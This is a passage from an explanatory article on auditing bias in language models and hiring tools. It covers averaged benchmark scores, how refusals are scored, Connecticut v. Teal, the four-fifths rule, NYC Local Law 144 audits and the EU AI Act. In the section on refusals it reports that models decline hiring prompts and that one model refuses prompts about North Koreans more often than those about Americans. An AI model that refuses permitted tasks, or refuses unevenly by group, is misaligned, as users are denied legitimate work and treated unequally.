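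In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. They made 40,726 requests involving hiring, lending and medical triage, using names that suggested different races and genders. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

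The hiring test that Guey and colleagues used therefore shows how a model breaks a tie when it is forced to choose. That matters to an employer who asks a model to pick between two similar finalists, but the test shows little about how the model would rank applicants of different quality.

### Choosing a model by its average

Guey and colleagues don't publish an average gap for each model, but it can be calculated from their table of scores. The figures below cover the nine models that took all eight unsaturated tests.

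| Model | Average gap | Average gap without Marked Personas | Average signed score | Hiring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **0.206** | 0.213 | −0.05 | **−0.62** |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.218 | 0.164 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.240 | 0.184 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.250 | 0.214 | −0.01 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.251 | 0.209 | +0.03 | −0.35 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.253 | 0.194 | +0.02 | −0.45 |
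| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.270 | 0.211 | +0.10 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.284 | 0.244 | −0.06 | −0.83 |
| Mistral Large | **0.340** | 0.281 | +0.09 | **0.00** |

GPT-5.2 has the smallest average gap, so an employer who used that average to pick a model for choosing between job candidates would pick GPT-5.2. But its hiring score of −0.62 is the third furthest from zero and means that it chose the woman in about 81 percent of decisions. Mistral Large has the largest average gap, mainly because of its scores on WinoBias (+0.83) and Marked Personas (+0.75), but it chose men and women equally often on the hiring test.

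The average is misleading for most of the other models too. Without the hiring test, the three models with the smallest average gaps are GPT-5.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which have the three largest gaps on hiring. The three with the largest averages, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiMo V2.5, have the three smallest hiring gaps. Within this group, a small average gap on the other tests does not indicate a small gap on hiring, but nine models are too few to show that this pattern would hold elsewhere.

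The employer shouldn't assume that Mistral Large is fair, either. The hiring test has only 12 prompts, and if the answers are independent, the difference between GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. A model that always picked the first candidate would also score 0.00 if the test showed each pair in both orders.

The ranking depends heavily on one test, Marked Personas. GPT-5.2 scores only +0.16 on it, while every other model scores at least +0.50. Without it, GPT-5.2 falls from first to sixth. Marked Personas accounts for 27 percent of the nine models' combined gaps and Discrim-Eval for less than 2 percent, although the average nominally gives them equal weight. A score of 0.5 on a persona test and a score of 0.5 on a decision test describe different behavior, and they aren't necessarily equally harmful just because both tests use a scale from −1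 to 1.

Signed averages hide even more, because opposite biases cancel. Kimi K2 has the signed average closest to zero, at −0.01, despite scoring +0.50 on Marked Personas and −0.66 on hiring. Guey and colleagues used signed averages to compare countries and got +0.03 for the US models and +0.02 for the Chinese ones. They found the two groups equivalent within a margin of 0.1, although individual scores ranged from about −0.6 to +0.7 in the US group and from −0.8 to +0.7 in the Chinese group. They warn that the country averages don't describe any single model.

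Other averages may also be unreliable when an organization has something limited to allocate. Cyberey et al. (2025) tested ten language models on two allocation tasks in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* Common bias metrics, including ones based on average performance gaps, did not reliably capture differences in what each group received.

### Scoring a refusal

Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer every question on the gender hiring test, explaining that it could not decide "based solely on names." Guey and colleagues consider this arguably the right response, but it leaves the model without a score on that test, so any average depends on how the auditor treats the refusals.

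| Treatment of Claude's refusals | Claude's average gap | Position among ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as no bias (0) | 0.204 | 1st, almost level with GPT-5.2 |
| Leave out the hiring test | 0.233 | 3rd |
| Count them as maximum bias (1) | 0.329 | 9th |

Existing benchmarks also differ in how they score refusals. Gomez-Vazquez, Morales and colleagues (2024) count refusals as passed tests in *A Leaderboard to Benchmark Ethical Biases in LLMs*, but admit that one could argue the opposite. In *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a refusal produces an empty answer and lowers the fairness score. One small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts on a mental health test, often because the prompts mentioned a minor or a teenager.

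Guey and colleagues suggest reporting refusals as a separate outcome beside the bias score. This is better than any of the three treatments in the table, because an employer then learns that the model will not do the task in that form. Refusals also depend on the question. Claude and GPT-5.2 both declined to choose between candidates by age but chose between them by social class.

A refusal rate for the whole test is still not enough, since a model may refuse prompts about one group more often than prompts about another. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. In the first set of prompts, it refused 43 of the 60 about North Koreans and 20 of the 60 about Americans. In the second set, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans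 and 33 about Americans.

Many audits discard refusals before scoring, which removes this disparity from the results. But including refusals made the measured bias smaller for most of the scoring tools that could distinguish the responses, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive. On the first set of prompts, one word-list method scored responses about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans when refusals were excluded. Including them lowered the ratio to 1.95, so bias against North Koreans appeared smaller even though the model refused prompts about them more often.

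Another word list showed a larger disparity, but only because it contained the word "can," which the software found in "I can't." Removing that word eliminated the increase.

The refusals came from only one model, and some may have been due to sanctions on North Korea rather than prejudice. Whatever the cause, a tool that scores one response at a time cannot show which group the model refuses more often. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the answers the model does give.

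### Leaderboards that average bias tests

Combined scores for language models, such as the 60-measure score by Zhao and colleagues, are common. The *LLM Leaderboard* from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) reports the share of tests each model passes in seven categories, including racism, ageism and gender, along with a mean score. Readers can check each category in its own column instead of relying on the mean. When Gomez-Vazquez and colleagues described the leaderboard in 2024, no model was best in every category.

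*HALF* combines twelve datasets into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is fairer. It gives severe harms, such as those in medicine and recruitment, three times the weight of mild ones. DeepSeek V3 scored 52 and ranked fourth of eight models, although it scored only 0.08 out of 1 on BiasMedQA, which adds misleading cues to medical questions. GPT-4.1 scored 48 overall and 0.10 on a mental health dataset.

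The extra weight does little to expose these results because six of the twelve datasets are in the severe category. BiasMedQA counts for only 11 percent of the combined score, compared with 8 percent under equal weights. Mekky and colleagues say that weighting by harm substantially changes the ranking, but their column of unweighted averages matches the BBQ scores. Weighting the twelve published scores equally gives DeepSeek V3 almost the same result, 53, and swaps only two neighboring pairs in the ranking of the eight models.

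Broader leaderboards average bias scores with scores for other qualities. In 2024 the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI and two research institutes scored models on dozens of categories related to EU law. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75, even though some models had shortcomings in key areas.

Some newer benchmarks report their results separately. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models distribute charitable aid, reports four scores, two about the decisions and two about consistency. None of its 14 models leads on both kinds. *Responsible AI Bench*, from Singapore's GovTech, gives separate results for refusing harmful requests, admitting ignorance and treating demographic groups equally. A single combined score could have hidden one model's poor fairness result. The model refused 90 percent of harmful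 requests, slightly above the average of 88 percent, but had the worst fairness score on the leaderboard, 0.92 compared with an average of 0.28.

GovTech's benchmark tests fairness by comparing testimonials written for students who are identical except for names that suggest different genders and ethnicities. It measures style and content separately and uses the largest statistically significant difference in each, so small differences don't dilute a large one. If the test is too small, though, a real difference may not reach significance and will be missed.

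Averaging can also hide severe bias within a single benchmark. Berrayana and colleagues give the example of two models scored from 0 (extremely biased) to 10 (unbiased). One scores 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half, while the other always scores 5. Because both models average 5, the researchers propose reporting the share of biased answers instead. But they count any answer below 6 as biased, so the first model would have 50 percent biased answers and the second 100 percent. Their measure would need a lower cutoff to single out the extreme answers.

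### Whether more tests would help

Guey and colleagues suggest three ways to get defensible rankings: use far more prompts, combine many tests, or rank only models that differ greatly in capability. The first is the most convincing. They estimate that to reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 prompts instead of 12, Marked Personas about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These figures are rough because the current reliability estimates are so uncertain.

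Combining tests reduces noise only if they measure something in common. If the average correlation between m tests is r, the reliability of their combined score is

$$\frac{m r}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Eight tests with an average correlation of 0.3 would give a score with a fairly high reliability of 0.77. But a W of 0.07 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.06, for which the formula gives no positive reliability. Adding more tests of the same mixed kind would mostly produce a ranking that depends on which tests the auditor included. The third suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the study's control, in which the tests still disagreed when the models differed widely in capability.

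The tests themselves also have limits. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten in their own software and have not yet checked the results against the originals. BiasLab is their own instrument, and they made the hiring test for this study. All the prompts are in English, but harmful stereotypes usually vary with the language of the prompt, according to Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), who studied more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages.

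An employer would learn more from extending the hiring test than from adding other tests. The longer test could use the employer's own job descriptions and realistic applications, swap the order of the candidates, and allow ties wherever the real hiring process does. The employer could then report the gap in selections separately from each group's refusal rate.

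## What audit rules require, test by test

### Connecticut v. Teal

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether an employer can use a good overall result to excuse a biased step in its selection process. Connecticut had provisionally promoted four Black employees to supervisor. They worked in the post for almost two years, but to keep it permanently they had to pass a written test, which all four failed.

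| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) |
| Promoted, as a share of those who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

The state made these promotions more than a year after the four employees sued and about a month before the trial. Among the people who had passed, it promoted Black candidates at about two and a half times the rate of white candidates. That reversed the overall figures in favor of Black candidates, and the state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

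Five of the nine justices rejected the argument. Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The majority reasoned that promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded. It wrote that Congress "never intended to give an employer license to discriminate against some employees" because it treated others in their group well. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills the job required.

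Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that this was a disparate-impact claim, which uses group figures to show that a neutral-looking practice falls harder on one group. He thought that plaintiffs who used group figures for one step could not stop the employer from answering with group figures for the whole process. He also feared that employers would abandon tests or hire by quota. He was right that the evidence concerned groups, but it served only to show that the test was suspect. The 22 Black candidates who failed the test lost their chance at promotion, however many others the state promoted.

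The analogy between *Teal* and fairness tests holds only partly. *Teal* compares one statistic, the share of people who get through, at different stages of a process, while an audit of a classifier compares several statistics of the same decisions. The majority's reasoning about compensation applies well to audits, since equal accuracy in both groups doesn't help an ill person in group 2 whom model A misses. But the ruling concerns a barrier that people must pass, and a positive predictive value is not such a barrier. If courts treated every fairness test like the written exam, an imperfect model normally couldn't satisfy them all when base rates differ.

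Powell also noticed that an employer could get around the ruling by merging the test score with other factors into a single decision. Then only the final decisions would count, even by the majority's reasoning. Many hiring models do this when they turn a résumé and a questionnaire into one score. When Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, it required plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but let them challenge a whole process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

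### The four-fifths rule

The trial court found that the written test had a disparate impact by using the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. For the written test the ratio is

$$\frac{54.17}{79.54} = 0.68$$

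Four-fifths of the white pass rate is 63.6 percent, so 31 of the 48 Black candidates needed to pass to meet the rule, but only 26 did. The final promotions also fail the rule, but against white candidates, whose promotion rate was only 0.59 of Black candidates' rate. The bottom line that the state offered as its defense would therefore count as evidence of adverse impact.

Under the same guidelines' bottom-line policy, agencies will usually not take action over one part of a selection process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. The Supreme Court read this as a policy about how agencies use their time, so a rejected candidate can still sue over any single step. A regulator with limited staff may reasonably start with overall figures, as long as nobody treats a good overall figure as proof that each step is fair.

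Software developers often treat the four-fifths rule as a general definition of fairness and declare a model fair if its selection-rate ratio is above 0.8. According to Fairlearn's guide, this is wrong in many scenarios. The rule is used as initial evidence in US employment cases and isn't valid outside them. Even in those cases, passing or failing the test doesn't settle whether there was illegal discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb," according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

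The screening example shows why the rule doesn't transfer. Model A's ratio is 0.053/0.095 = 0.56 and model B's is 0.142/0.227 = 0.63, so both fail, but A selects a smaller share of group 2 and B a smaller share of group 1. Model A could also reach a ratio of 1 by raising more false alarms in group 2, without detecting any more ill people.

Another misuse of the four-fifths rule is to turn it into a limit of 0.2 on differences, as Yuan and Wang did for COMPAS. Selection rates of 5 and 20 percent differ by 0.15, which is within that limit, but their ratio is 0.25, far below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

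The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority, and the EEOC then moved to close disparate-impact complaints. A federal memo in June 2026 argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII itself (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). But an order or a memo cannot repeal what Congress enacted in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue. One current case Mills lists, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests whether the vendor of an AI hiring tool can face discrimination claims. Employers therefore still have a legal reason to check their selection rates, though a challenge is now more likely to come from a plaintiff or a state than from the EEOC.

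### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit before they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, and to repeat it every year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) ties the required calculation to the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

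The calculation is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a category that scores above the median. The rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), require separate calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by their combinations. With the two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories on the federal reporting form, an audit can contain 23 ratios. The employer must publish all of them, along with the rates and the number of applicants in each category.

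Publishing each category's impact ratio separately prevents one kind of masking, in which an average hides a low ratio. Suppose 13 of the 14 combined categories have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 0.3. The average is 0.95, but a reader of the published table would see the 0.3. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must explain why and still report the category's size and rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

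But all 23 ratios come from the same fairness test. The law doesn't require auditors to compare true positive rates, false positive rates or predictive values, so an audit could report perfect ratios for a tool that picks well-qualified men but chooses women at random. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these "disparate impact audits" because they measure only one kind of bias. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit doesn't check validity, meaning whether the scores measure what the job requires.

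The objection is sound, but error rates are hard to measure in hiring. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so it cannot count the good candidates whom the tool rejected. It can calculate selection rates without this information. A city could still require error-rate tests where an employer has independent ratings of applicants, for example from a trial in which recruiters assess everyone.

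The test for scoring tools has a further weakness, because employers rarely set their cutoff at the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, the ratio for the people it selects is 2/18, or 0.11.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which reintroduces averaging. For example, ten employers might have equal numbers of applicants. Nine select 40 percent of men and 40 percent of women, while the tenth selects 40 percent of men and 10 percent of women. The pooled rate for women is 37 percent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93. The tenth employer could post that audit if it had contributed its data, even though its own ratio is 0.25.

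The employers do not have to be hiring for the same type of job, according to DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Dunham reports that a Stanford study found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3. DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results." Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a separate city commission enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

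The rules use weights only to decide which tools need an audit, and do not address how to weigh one fairness result against another. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, uses it to overrule other conclusions, or gives it more weight than any other criterion. An employer that gives 40 percent of the weight to a tool's score, 40 percent to an interview and 20 percent to references could therefore fall outside the law, but would be covered if it changed the split to 41, 39 and 20.

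### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organizations. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

An earlier study of 13 audit reports found that 96 percent of their 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8 and the results were independent, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56 percent chance of at least one low result. Nearly all the ratios in a set of audits can therefore pass even when half of the tools have a problem with some group.

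Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, since the combined categories are often small. DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, and the rules do not require confidence intervals, so readers have to judge from the published counts whether a ratio of, for example, 0.7 reflects a real disparity.

Missing data is a larger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *s* selected people among *n* applicants, and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

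$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The reported impact ratio is 1. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27 percent, and the ratio would be 0.67. Under this worst-case assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios in the study could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, 28 percent would be below 0.8. The second assumption is more realistic, but neither the auditor nor the reader can check it.

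Many audits also miscalculated the ratio or interpreted it differently. The ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet 54 percent of the audits contained one above 1, generally because the auditor had not used the group with the highest selection rate as the comparison. Other audits used invented data, which the rules allow when an employer lacks enough real data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which produces roughly equal rates for every group however the tool treats real applicants.

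Pooling made it hard to tell whose applicants an audit described. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted a report on tools from HireVue, a video-interview company. The reports contained results that appeared to come from the same analyses. A job seeker reading one of them can't tell how much of it concerns the employer that posted it.

The law does not set a standard for passing, so auditors and vendors make their own judgments. Warden AI's dashboard for the recruiting software company Beamery colored results green, yellow or red. Every result for the tool was green, meaning "clear," but the audit relied entirely on test data. Another auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, even where most applicants' demographic information was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor marked anything as failed. One vendor claimed that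 its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases," though the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group.

These statements give an overall verdict without explaining how much each result counted toward it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws let auditors reach a verdict, as financial auditors do, but only under published guidelines for deriving it from the results. Those guidelines would have to state whether one severe ratio is enough to fail a tool. Otherwise, an auditor could follow them and still let an average hide the severe ratio.

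### Compliance and enforcement

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes how student researchers visited the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in New York and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices about automated tools. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The employer may use no covered tool, may have interpreted the definition narrowly, or may have ignored the law.

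The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors examined 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one. A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

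Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their firm conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but other evidence also suggests a change. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* described a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department contacts them. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but the law would still require only one fairness test and no particular result.

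### One dataset, different criteria

Auditors can reach different verdicts on the same decisions just by using different criteria. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, trained decision trees to predict income from the Adult census data. They then applied the tests and limits from the online demonstrations of AIF360 and Aequitas, and the impact ratio from the New York law. The table gives the absolute values of the results.

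| Criteria | What the test compares | Women and men | Non-white and white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Selection rates, difference | 0.158, bias | 0.072, no bias |
| AIF360 | Selection rates, ratio | 2.85, bias | 1.56, bias |
| AIF360 | True positive rates, difference | 0.052, no bias | 0.012, no bias |
| AIF360 | Average odds difference | 0.058, no bias | 0.017, no bias |
| Aequitas | Number of people selected, ratio | 0.17, failed | 0.11, failed |
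| Aequitas | Selection rates, ratio | 0.35, failed | 0.64, failed |
| Aequitas | False positive rates, ratio | 0.33, failed | 0.70, failed |
| Aequitas | False negative rates, ratio | 1.12, passed | 1.03, passed |
| Aequitas | False discovery rates, ratio | 1.20, passed | 1.25, passed |
| Aequitas | False omission rates, ratio | 0.33, passed | 0.56, passed |
| New York law | Selection rates, ratio | 0.365, bias | 0.614, bias |

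On race, the model fails one of AIF360's four tests, three of Aequitas's six and the only test in the New York law. An auditor who reported the share of failed tests would therefore get 25, 50 or 100 percent, depending on which set of tests they used. The New York figures come from a different part of the data, but the ratios are similar, so the difference in data explains little of the disagreement.

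Much of the disagreement between tests comes from whether they use ratios or differences. AIF360's first two tests for race compare the same two selection rates, which the published results imply are about 20 and 13 percent. The difference of 7 points is within the limit of 10 points, but the ratio is far outside its limit. For sex, the results imply false positive rates of roughly 9.5 percent for men and 3 percent for women. Aequitas fails the model because one rate is about three times the other. AIF360 includes the same disparity in its average odds difference as a gap of about 6 points, and the model passes.

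Some of the verdicts need correcting. Aequitas normally accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25, so the false omission rates of 0.33 and 0.56 should have failed. The test on the number of people selected penalizes the model partly because the data contains fewer women and fewer non-white people. The New York law has no pass mark, so the researchers added the verdict of "bias" in the last row themselves.

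Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work with the audit company Eticas.ai, argue for its method over all three. The method also compares the training data with the general population, and this comparison showed that white people and men were overrepresented in the data. Their best argument is that equal selection rates can hide a lack of applicants. An employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 1 of 2 female applicants has a perfect impact ratio, but it may have discouraged women from applying. The method groups its measurements into warning signals and then combines those into a diagnosis. The paper gives no weights or formula for that last step, so two auditors using the method could disagree about which signal matters most.

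### The EU AI Act and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act covers more uses than the New York law but is less specific about tests. It classifies systems used for tasks such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. They must also document how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts and explain why their performance metrics suit the system.

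The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. Anyone planning an audit should check which date now applies.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021, explains fairness tests such as demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. The IEEE 7003-2024 standard covers the process of managing bias, including how to choose validation data, state the limits of a system's intended use, and record decisions about bias over the system's life.

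| Rule or standard | Fairness tests required | Combining or weighting | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidelines | Selection rates | None across tests | Ratio of 0.8, as evidence only |
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates | None | None |
| EU AI Act | None named | None | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | None | None | None |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | No fixed list | None | None |
| India's TEC 57050:2023 | The auditor chooses | Root mean square, equal weights | Score of 0.9, in the 2022 paper behind it |

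India's standard is the only one in the table with a formula for combining tests, and it gives every chosen test the same weight. None of the others specifies whether a gap in true positive rates should count more than a gap in accuracy. Auditors can set priorities using the fairness tree or the weights used in face recognition, but none of the rules in the table requires this.

DCWP says its requirements are minimums, so a New York auditor could add true positive rates wherever the data allows. The auditor could also add an average of all the impact ratios, but the employer would still have to publish each one.

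The EU's approach gives less protection against masking. The Act requires developers to document a system's accuracy for the specific groups it will be used on, but lets them choose the metrics if they justify the choice. The supplier of model A could report the share of correct decisions, which is almost the same in both groups. To find the gap in detection, a regulator would have to ask for the true positive rates.
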